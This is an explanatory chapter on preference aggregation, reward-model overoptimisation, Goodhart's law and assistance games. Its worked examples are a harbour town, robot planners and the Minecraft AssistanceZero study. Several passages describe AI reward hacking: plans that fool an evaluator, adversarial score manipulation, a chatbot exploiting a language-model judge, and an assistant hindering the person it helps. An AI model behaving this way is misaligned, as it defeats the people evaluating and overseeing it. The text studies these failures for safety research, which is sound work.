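Harsanyi's argument for fixed weights is easiest to accept when everyone agrees on the likely results of each plan. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what changes when people disagree, using an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An equal split gives each a utility of 20. A promise to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green gives each an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the promise, but a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities cannot make it.

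An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if no other would be better for one person without being worse for somebody else. Critch and Russell proved that when people's beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal machine has to do two things. It must use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, updating them as evidence comes in. It must also change the weights over time:

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the person gave to what has happened since

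*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) had derived the same rule slightly earlier. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested it in a simple simulated environment.

Suppose the town's port supporters start with a weight of 0.6 and the neighbours with 0.4. The supporters think there is a 90% chance that ship traffic will grow in the first year, and the neighbours put it at 30%. If traffic doesn't grow, the supporters' weight is multiplied by 0.1 and the neighbours' by 0.7. The supporters then have 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28), or 18%, of the total weight. If traffic grows, they have 82%. Both sides could accept this rule in advance, because each expects its own prediction to be right.

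The rule makes most sense for companies or states that might otherwise build rival systems. Critch and Russell hope that it will make sharing a machine more attractive than racing to build separate ones. It has serious drawbacks as a way to treat the residents of a town. The shopkeeper near the river thinks the risk of a flood is 10%. If the port goes ahead and her home floods, her weight falls to a quarter of what it would have been if she had known the true risk of 40%. The planner would give her interests less weight just when she most needed its help. A related problem arises with the cake. Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet, but whatever the colour of the cake, their utilities add up to 30 instead of the 40 they would get from sharing it.

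The theorem also assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Most of the town's residents have probably not done this. The council could first show everyone the flood map and the shipping forecasts, which might remove much of the disagreement before it had to consider weights. It could then use one set of forecasts for everybody and keep the weights fixed. The planner could no longer offer bets that both sides want, but no resident would lose influence for guessing wrong.

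### Models that vote for a food donation service

A few projects have applied these ideas outside the laboratory. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with an on-demand service that transports donated food. The service needed an algorithm that would match donations with recipients while balancing efficiency against equity. For instance, a nearby recipient may be quicker to reach, but a more distant one may need the food more.

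The researchers let the people affected by the algorithm shape it. Each participant chose between pairs of options and built a computer model of their own views about who should receive donations. The models then voted on the participants' behalf, so people didn't have to vote on every delivery. This also avoids a weakness of pooled training, because each model is linked to the person whose views it represents.

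Participants in *WeBuildAI* felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. *WeBuildAI* also reports that taking part in the design made the process fairer, improved how the algorithm distributed donations, and taught participants more about algorithms. Building the models exposed inconsistencies in the decisions the organisation's staff had been making.

A participant's confidence in the model is weaker evidence than a comparison of the model's votes with the participant's own later decisions, particularly since people's answers to moral questions can change from day to day. The case was also easier than the riverbank, because the two groups in the harbour town want opposite things. In preference data from this project, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people mostly agreed about which features should count in a recipient's favour, and differed mainly in how much.

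### Choosing a rule for the riverbank

The council can compare the rules by their results in the town, if it accepts that the residents' utilities are comparable.

| Rule | Result | Average utility | Utility of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Park | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Best for the worse-off, plans only | Park | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Best for the worse-off, lotteries allowed | Park with a 55% chance | 0.55 | 0.55 |
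| Each group gets its own favourite | Impossible with one riverbank | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Majority vote | Port | 0.36 | 0 |
| Random resident decides | Port with a 60% chance | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Harsanyi's theorem supports averaging, which takes account of everyone who would gain or lose. But averaging allows any loss to one person if enough others gain. If the port supporters valued the port at 1 and the park at 0.3, the port would win by 0.60 to 0.58, and the neighbours would get nothing. The average also depends on how strong each resident's preferences are, which the council can't easily measure and residents have a reason to exaggerate.

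A rule that protects the worst-off prevents such sacrifices, but it can be wasteful if taken literally. If lotteries are allowed, it replaces a guaranteed park with something close to a coin toss. The port supporters' utility rises from 0.50 to 0.55, while the neighbours lose almost half of theirs. It is usually better to guarantee everyone a minimum. The planner would then pick the plan with the highest average utility among those that leave nobody below, say, 0.4. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their model, this is the same as averaging with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

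They tried several such minimums on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Without a minimum, some people did worse than if the chatbot had picked its answers at random. The minimums prevented the losses they were set to prevent, but average welfare fell, mainly because satisfying a few people's preferences made everyone else worse off.

Personalising avoids much of the conflict when people can have different things. The college chatbot could give the grant information to the students who need it and leave it out for the rest. It would have to know something about each student's income, which some would rather not reveal. The harbour planner can do the same for smaller decisions, such as ferry times or which homes get soundproofing, but not for the riverbank itself.

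A vote gives the worst figures in the table, but there are good reasons to trust its result. It doesn't require anyone to compare strengths of preference, residents can check the count, and with only two plans they have no reason to vote dishonestly. It also leaves the decision with the residents. With the other rules, somebody has to set the weights or the minimum, and Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that this concentrates power in whoever does it. Pooled training only makes that power harder to see, because choosing whom to ask already sets the weights.

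The council could also publish the table before the vote. Port supporters who learn what the port would do to their neighbours may not vote purely for themselves. They would vote for the park if they gave about a quarter of the weight to the town's average utility and the rest to their own.

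## Searching for the highest-scored future

So far the council has compared two or three plans, but a planner can compare thousands. It could vary the length of the quays, the depth of the channel and the size of the park, forecast the results of each combination, and recommend the one with the highest score. Comparing more plans makes the planner more likely to find a very good one, but also more likely to include one whose score is far too high, and either could have the highest score.

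### The best of a thousand plans

Suppose the planner scores 1,000 plans, and each score contains an error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores are accurate on average, and each is as likely to be too high as too low.

If all the plans are equally good, their scores differ only because of the errors. The largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 on average, so the planner recommends a plan that seems about 3.2 points better than average but is actually no better. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It can occur even if no forecast is biased, because the plan with the highest score tends to have a large positive error.

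Now suppose the true values of the plans vary as much as the errors do. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of this lead is real. If true values and errors are independent, normally distributed and average 0:

expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

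Both variances are 1 here, so the winner is worth about half its score, or 2.3. A plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and searching with a perfect score would find one worth 3.2. The search therefore still helps a great deal, even though this score picks the better of two random plans only 75% of the time. If the errors were three times as large as the true differences between plans, the winner would still be worth about 1.0.

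The same formula can correct the exaggeration. If all the forecasts are equally uncertain, the correction shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. If some are less certain than others, it can change the ranking. Suppose an ordinary park scores 2 with a standard error of 0.5, and a floating port scores 3 with a standard error of 2. The corrected scores are 1.6 for the park and 0.6 for the port, so the park is better. But the designers need to know how large the errors are, and they usually know least about the most unusual plans.

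### When more search does harm

With errors of this kind, comparing more plans increases how much the chosen plan's score overstates its true value, but the chosen plan is still better on average. A stronger search lowers the true value only if the errors follow a different pattern.

Suppose a fault in the preference model also gives one plan in 1,000 a score of 100, whatever the plan is worth. The table shows the average true value of the highest-scored plan. In the third column, the fault affects ordinary plans, whose true value averages 0. In the last column, it affects only harmful plans with a true value of −5.

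| Plans compared | No fault | Fault in ordinary plans | Fault in harmful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If such errors are independent of a plan's true value, a strong search can end up no better than picking a plan at random. It does worse than random only if the large errors are concentrated in bad plans.

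This can easily happen with a learned score. A preference model is least reliable about futures unlike those in its training data, and a strong search finds many such futures. In ReQueST, people label the highest-scored imagined futures partly to catch these mistakes.

A test on random pairs of plans would probably miss the fault. Only about two pairs in 1,000 contain an affected plan, so the fault lowers the score's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But it can determine which plan the planner picks from thousands.

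Researchers discuss these effects under the name of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that has four kinds:

- **Regressional:** the score contains random noise, as in the first example with 1,000 plans.
- **Extremal:** the score is reliable for ordinary plans but not for extreme ones.
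- **Causal:** the score rewards something that accompanies good results without causing them. For example, rich towns may have more bandstands, but building bandstands won't make a town rich.
- **Adversarial:** the system being scored deliberately manipulates the score.

### Features the score leaves out

A score can measure everything it covers correctly and still fail because it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this case under four main assumptions:

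- The person always prefers more of each valued attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The score rises with every attribute it includes but omits at least one.
- The system keeps raising the score as far as it can.

Suppose the harbour town values jobs, trade, quiet and flood safety equally, and its true utility is the sum of their four levels. No level can fall below 0, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so each extra point of an attribute uses up more of that 100 than the last. The preference model counts only jobs and trade. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same limit for a website that recommends content, where the score counts advertising revenue and engagement but omits diversity and community well-being.

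| | Jobs | Trade | Quiet | Flood safety | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| After some search | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| After more search | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| At the highest score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The town benefits at first because it started with few jobs. Later, further gains in jobs and trade require larger losses of quiet and safety, and the last 0.1 points of the score come with a loss of almost 2 points of true utility. When the score keeps rising while true utility falls, this is called overoptimisation.

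Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If any quiet were left, the planner could trade it for slightly more jobs. How bad this is depends on how low the minimum is. They also prove that true utility can fall below any level under two further conditions: at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, and pushing the world in any direction eventually leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns typically satisfy the second condition.

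The theorem doesn't identify when the council should stop, and it covers only attributes that the planner can trade for a higher score. One possible remedy is to make the planner leave every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. However, the designers would have to protect things they had not thought to list. In the model, people can also revise the score as conditions change, for example by adding quiet when it becomes scarce, if they do so often enough to keep up with the system.

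Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much people would have to tell a very capable system before it was safe to let it maximise a fixed score for outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that is no higher than what the system would achieve by acting without any knowledge. The information needed to avoid this is at least

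bits ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the system could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. D is a KL divergence that grows with the gap between the safety threshold and what the system would achieve by maximising an arbitrary goal. If p is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary goal gives about 0.01, then D is about 2.3 and people must supply at least 2.3 million bits, with each comparison supplying at most one bit.

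The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Real preference models generalise between outcomes, so the calculation is not an estimate for a real system. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same value. They argue that the requirement would usually stay very large, because a whole group may be as hard to reach as a single outcome. They also prove that, for any amount of information, some score combined with sufficiently weak search does better than acting without knowledge, but they don't prove that a particular learned score would.

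### How true quality rises and falls in language models

Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements of overoptimisation in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large preference model to supply the "true" scores. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements and then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly.

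In one method, called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary answers, and it grows slowly with n. α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the search begins to do harm. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the true score rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

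Larger preference models and more comparisons generally raised the true score and reduced the harm. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the preference models did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. Their experiments could not detect mistakes in the large model itself, so the results understate how far the chosen answers might depart from what people want.

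*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule linking the number of comparisons to the safe amount of search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence from ordinary behaviour, the achievable gain grows roughly as

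√min(log M, K)

Search beyond a K of about log M therefore adds risk but no achievable gain, so in best-of-n, n should grow roughly in proportion to M. The achievable gain grows very slowly with more comparisons. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large preference model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

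### Goodhart in the Planner

All these measurements come from language models. Bakshi and Bose tested whether overoptimisation also affects their robot planners, which act on a weighted average of the sequences they compare.

Each simulated robot started with a behaviour copied from earlier recordings. The planner added random variations and scored the resulting sequences of actions. In a gentle search, it gave the sequences fairly similar weights, while in a hard search it put nearly all the weight on the highest-scored ones. For comparison, the researchers ran the planner with the true score.

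Two walking robots learned from 2,000 comparisons made by crowd workers. On the robot-arm tasks, which included opening a drawer and sliding a plate, the comparisons came from a program that made occasional mistakes or from the authors, who compared pairs of clips in random order without seeing the true scores. The table shows the average true return, the total true score over a run.

| Task and comparisons | Copied behaviour | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true score |
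|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah robot, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper robot, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 from a program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 from one author | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 from a program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The largest drop came in the drawer runs with human comparisons, where the drawer stayed shut all 20 times. Hard search scored 76% below the copied behaviour, even though the preference model had the highest accuracy in the study on held-back answers, at 97%. Hopper did worse than its copied behaviour even with the true score, so the learned score was not the only problem. Hopper often fell over because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead.

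The 97% figure left out the hardest cases, the 55 of 300 pairs for which the author had answered "can't tell." When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true return and trained the model again, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never did when they used only the 245 decided pairs, also ordered by true return. A planner choosing among many similar proposals has to make the close comparisons that a person can reasonably skip.

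On the drawer task with 500 comparisons from the program, the preference model ranked 88% of the held-back pairs correctly. But on the planner's own proposals, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. In some runs, the arm moved into a corner it had never visited in the recordings, which the model rated highly. With human comparisons, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

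Search did help on a task in which the arm opens a window. The true return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, regardless of the number of comparisons. Random variations did little damage to the copied behaviour on this task, and the preference model ranked them well enough to more than offset that damage.

### How much search a score can support

Bakshi and Bose also proved a limit on the damage from errors in the score:

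guaranteed gain = predicted gain − σ × s

The predicted gain is how much higher the selected proposals score than the average proposal. σ is the standard deviation of the score's errors across the proposals, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights the proposals. If the planner divides the weight equally among the k highest-scored of N proposals, s = √(N/k − 1). An error that affects every proposal equally does no harm, because it doesn't change the choice.

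Suppose the planner has 256 proposals with normally distributed scores, the standard deviation of the scores is 1, and σ is 0.5.

| Proposals used | Predicted gain | Largest possible loss from errors | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 128 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best 64 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Best 8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| Best 1 | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |

A negative number means that a loss of that size is possible, not that the planner will lose. With the independent normal errors of the first example, choosing the highest-scored proposal would give the largest average gain, but the guarantee covers the worst pattern of errors with the same standard deviation. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no search can guarantee a gain.

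The difficulty is to find σ without knowing the true scores. The calibrated rule estimates it from the planner's own proposals:

1. A person or another reliable evaluator ranks 100 pairs of proposals.
2. The program calculates c, the share that the preference model ranks the same way, and estimates the correlation between scores and true returns as ρ = sin(π(c − ½)).
3. It estimates σ as √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores.
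4. Before each movement, it chooses the search strength with the best guarantee for that σ. If ρ is zero or negative, it doesn't search.

For example, if the model and the evaluator agree on 75 of the 100 pairs and the scores have a standard deviation of 1, ρ and the estimated σ are both about 0.71.

With true returns as the evaluator, the robot succeeded at the drawer and plate tasks in every run and kept 86% to 94% of the copied behaviour's return. With the human-trained model, the rule never selected search. This is a modest success, since the robot would have done slightly better on the drawer and plate tasks by running the copied behaviour directly. The rule helped a little on Hopper but lost some of the benefit of search on the window task.

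A real robot would need a person to rank the proposals, and that person can't expose a mistake they share with the preference model. When the author whose comparisons had trained the model also ranked the proposals, the rule relied too heavily on the model, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked them, the rule searched very little, and the drawer opened in every run.

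Labelling examples from the planner's own runs worked better. The researchers trained a model on 250 of the program's comparisons, let the planner search with it, and used another 250 comparisons to judge the resulting behaviour. The average return under hard search rose to 834, compared with 504 when all 500 comparisons came from earlier recordings. Combining several models trained this way and penalising their disagreement raised it to 975, above the 898 achieved by copying behaviour. This suggests that a council with a limited number of questions should use some of them on the plans its planner proposes.

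The evidence is still limited. All the tasks were simulations, the preference models were small, and most results average only 10 runs. The two authors, Bakshi and Bose, were the only people who labelled the arm tasks. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the code, derivations and text, and say they reviewed all of it. They have submitted the preprint for publication, but it has not yet passed peer review.

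### Errors in the world model

A planner can also choose a plan because the forecast is wrong. Bakshi and Bose replaced the true simulator with a learned world model in two of their tasks. Harder search again lowered the return when the planner used a learned score, but still beat the copied behaviour when it used the true score. The world model was therefore not the main problem in those tests, although it can be elsewhere. Younger (2026) warns in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* that planners tend to find inputs for which a learned model wrongly predicts high returns or complete safety. If the model learned only from old recordings, the planner can't correct those predictions by trying the actions.

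*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that, apart from trivial cases, every world model that doesn't rank all ways of acting correctly is exploitable if the planner can make arbitrarily small changes to its behaviour. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal behaviour doesn't prevent this. The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions. The reversals may be too small to matter.

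The paper therefore calculates how far ahead a planner can look while avoiding large reversals. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the council accepts reversals of up to 1 point in total value. If the world model's probabilities are never wrong by more than 1 percentage point, the planner can safely look 11 steps ahead. With errors of up to 0.01 percentage points, it can look 101 steps ahead, so looking about ten times as far requires a model about 100 times as accurate.

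For a planner that looks about twenty steps ahead, one for each year, the limit on errors is roughly 0.3 percentage points. No forecaster can promise that accuracy for trade or public money. The limit describes the worst possible case, so a less accurate forecast may still rank the port and the park correctly. But the limit is still a reason to build in stages and forecast again after each one.

### Comparing the remedies

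The simplest remedy is **weaker search**, in which the planner compares fewer plans or spreads its weight over more of them. This works against every kind of error, but it also gives up good plans, and the right search strength varies by task.

An **ensemble** is a group of preference models trained separately. A cautious planner lowers a future's score when the models disagree about it. This helps if they disagree about the futures that one of them overrates. But models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistakes. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, the models' disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

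| Average true return | Drawer, program's comparisons | Drawer, human comparisons | Plate, program's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied behaviour | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, one model | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated rule | 840 | 852 | 959 |

**Staying near known behaviour** means penalising plans that the system would rarely have chosen before. RLHF usually does this with a penalty on KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

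A KL penalty also gives little protection against a rare and extremely overrated plan. Suppose the system would normally choose such a plan one time in a million. Raising its chance to 1 in 100 produces only about 0.08 units of KL divergence, compared with about 5.9 for choosing the best of 1,000 answers. If the plan's false score is high enough, the increase in expected score far exceeds the penalty.

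**Quantilisation**, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits this more directly. The planner takes a trusted source of plans, such as those human engineers would propose, and picks at random from the top 10% by score. No plan can then be more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source.

In the earlier example, where one plan in 1,000 is harmful but scores 100, quantilisation picks a harmful plan 1% of the time. Its average true value is about 1.2, compared with −2.3 for choosing the best of 1,000. Without the fault, quantilisation still averages about 1.2, but choosing the best of 1,000 would average 2.3. The protection weakens if the planner makes many decisions. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of at least one harmful choice in 100 decisions is 63%. Quantilisation is therefore better suited to planning a town's riverbank than to controlling a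 robot that chooses a new movement many times a second.

### Turner's objection to searching against an evaluator

These remedies keep the same design, in which one part of the system rates plans and another searches for highly rated ones. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected to the design itself in 2022. He argued that a search for highly rated plans does not distinguish good plans from plans that merely fool the evaluator. The evaluator must therefore not be fooled by any plan the search can produce, and a more capable search requires an evaluator that is harder to fool. Even a wise person would be an unsafe evaluator, because some plans might deceive that person too.

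Turner contrasts this with how people act on what they care about. A resident's concern for her neighbours influences which actions she thinks of. She doesn't look through every possible action for the one she would rate as kindest, and she doesn't want to find a plan that tricks her own judgement. Turner would prefer to train AI systems whose values guide them in this way.

One reply is that a capable system has to choose between plans somehow, even if it has no separate evaluator. The optimiser's curse affects any system that chooses the best-looking of many options by an imperfect standard, even one that sincerely cares about the town and isn't trying to fool anyone. Turner's defenders can answer that such a system would know its judgement was fallible and would distrust a plan that looked too good. But engineers can also build some of that caution into an ordinary planner by correcting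 uncertain scores or limiting the search.

Another reply is that nobody knows how to give a system such values reliably. Developers would still have to judge its behaviour during training, and it could learn to satisfy their judgement instead of caring about the town. They would also lose the explicit score that engineers can check against a planner's proposals.

Turner's objection is most convincing when the search is strong and the score is fixed. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, that combination did worse than the copied behaviour on every task in the table above. The window task and the drawer runs with new comparisons suggest that search against a learned evaluator can still help if the evaluator ranks the planner's own proposals well.

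## Learning what people want while helping them

The remedies in the last section repair the score or limit the search before the planner acts. A planner can also keep learning what people want while it works, and choose its actions partly to learn more. The standard model of this is the assistance game, which formalizes Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain about its objective. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the model to two papers from 2014 and 2016, which called it a "hidden-goal MDP" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

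### The parts of the game

An assistance game consists of:

- states s, such as what stands on the riverbank;
- actions for the person, aᴴ, and for the machine, aᴿ;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both have acted;
- a goal parameter θ, which only the person sees, such as "port" or "park";
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both receive;
- the probability of each starting state and goal before anyone acts.

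The two players look for the pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward:

E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

Here t counts the steps and γ is the discount factor. The person's strategy can depend on θ, but the machine's can depend only on the states and actions it has seen so far. The reward depends on the true goal, so a plan gets no extra reward for merely looking good to the person.

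If the designers fix a model of how the person behaves, they only have to work out how the machine should act. The machine gives each goal the person might have a probability, updates the probabilities after everything the person does, and plans using all of them. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

### What a question is worth

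Suppose the harbour planner serves one resident and thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants the port and a 40% chance that she wants the park. Matching her wish is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

| What the planner does | Expected payoff | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the port now | 0.6 | |
| Asks, and the answer is always right | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Asks, and the answer is right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 |
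| Asks, and the answer is right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0 |

In the third row, the resident wants the port and says so with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and wants the park and says so with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The planner's best choice is to follow her answer in both cases, so the expected value is 0.8. In the last row, the answer "park" only makes the two wishes equally likely, so it gives the planner no reason to change its plan. The planner should ask only if the answer is worth more than the resident's time.

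The same reasoning can favour waiting. Suppose the planner will learn the resident's wish in a year, and a year's delay reduces the payoff by 0.1. Dredging the river for the port now has an expected payoff of 0.6, while waiting has one of 0.9. Better still, the planner could spend the year clearing derelict sheds, which both plans require, and lose no time. A planner with a fixed score that favours the port would dredge immediately, because by its own calculation waiting loses 0.1 and gains nothing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls this kind of problem a delayed specification assistance game, in which the machine learns the true goal after some time and can't learn anything about it before then.

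Sometimes the planner should act first and let the resident correct it. If it only has to draw a plan, it can draw the port and redraw it if she objects. Suppose answering a question and correcting a drawing each make her worse off by 0.1. She would always have to answer the question, but she needs to correct the drawing only 40% of the time, so drawing first makes her worse off by only 0.04 on average. This doesn't work for dredging, which a correction can't undo.

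### An assistant that calculates the value of asking

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds these calculations into REVOIR, a method for assistants that use language models. The language model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

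A common alternative is to ask whichever question reduces uncertainty most, but this can waste questions. Suppose the harbour planner also thinks the resident is equally likely to want green or black lamp posts. Her answer would provide 1 bit of information, compared with 0.97 bits for an answer about the port and the park, so a planner using this rule would ask about the lamp posts.

In a simulated household, REVOIR had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given other users' profiles as examples, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model other researchers had trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, some users could correct the assistant after it answered. With these users, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges in total, including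 corrections, while the other methods needed more. Reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, and their answers did not consistently improve.

Language models played the users in these tests, so the results may not carry over to real people. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. In the harbour example, an assistant that does this would never ask a question whose answer is right 60% of the time, since one such answer is worth nothing. But two independent answers of that quality are together worth about 0.05, because the planner would switch to the park if both favoured it.

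### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts building it on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces. The assistant can't see the blueprint or talk to the person, but it can watch and help. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both of them 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1 point.

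Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks and adding another training signal raised the share of the house it built to 7%. They warn that rewarding only its own blocks could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

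Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Before each action, it does the following:

1. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house, and predicts what the person will do next.
2. The program simulates many sequences of its own actions and the person's likely responses.
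3. It scores each sequence by averaging the reward over the houses it considers possible.
4. It favours the actions that did best in the simulations.

For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that a wall block belongs in a space and a 40% chance that the space should stay empty. Placing the block has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the probabilities were reversed, the expected reward would be −0.2, so the assistant would do better to wait. It can dig a foundation much earlier, because it can do that without knowing much about the rest of the house.

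A simulated person working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 placements and removals. With AssistanceZero's help, the pair completed 80%, and the person needed 158. The assistant built 27% of the house. After training, it did just as well without the simulations, so their main benefit was in training the network.

### Choosing a model of the person

The assistant needs a model of the person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. The table shows four of the models. A lower prediction error means the model gave a higher probability to what people did.

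| Model of the person | Share of house built after 10 minutes | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately follows the noisy-choice model | 99% | 12.2 |
| Plans for the highest reward | 100% | 6.9 |
| Imitates the recordings | 41% | 1.9 |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 75% | 2.0 |
| Real people | 80% | |

The two models that assumed people pursue the reward, with or without noise, built much faster than people do, predicted human actions badly, and produced the worst assistants. This is a concern for preference learning in general, which usually relies on the noisy-choice model. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because small mistakes accumulated. The researchers chose the model that combines imitation with planning.

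They then used this model to compare AssistanceZero with two common ways to train assistants. One assistant learned to predict a builder's next action, as code-completion tools do. The other started as a copy of the first, then learned to imitate a human expert helping someone build.

| Assistant | Placements and removals by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
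| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

The comparison is less decisive than it looks from these numbers. Only nine of the recorded sessions included the expert helper, so the imitator had little to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not test full RLHF. They argue that RLHF is hard to apply here because people can't easily judge a single move, such as a step to the left.

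Sixteen people then tried the assistants. After a practice round, each built the same house four times: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. They rated the imitator 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

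Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. This would reward the chatbot for asking about the task, not for fooling the user. In Minecraft, a program compares each block with the blueprint, but a language model judge can make mistakes. The chatbot could learn to exploit those mistakes, which would bring back overoptimisation.

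### Assistance in one round

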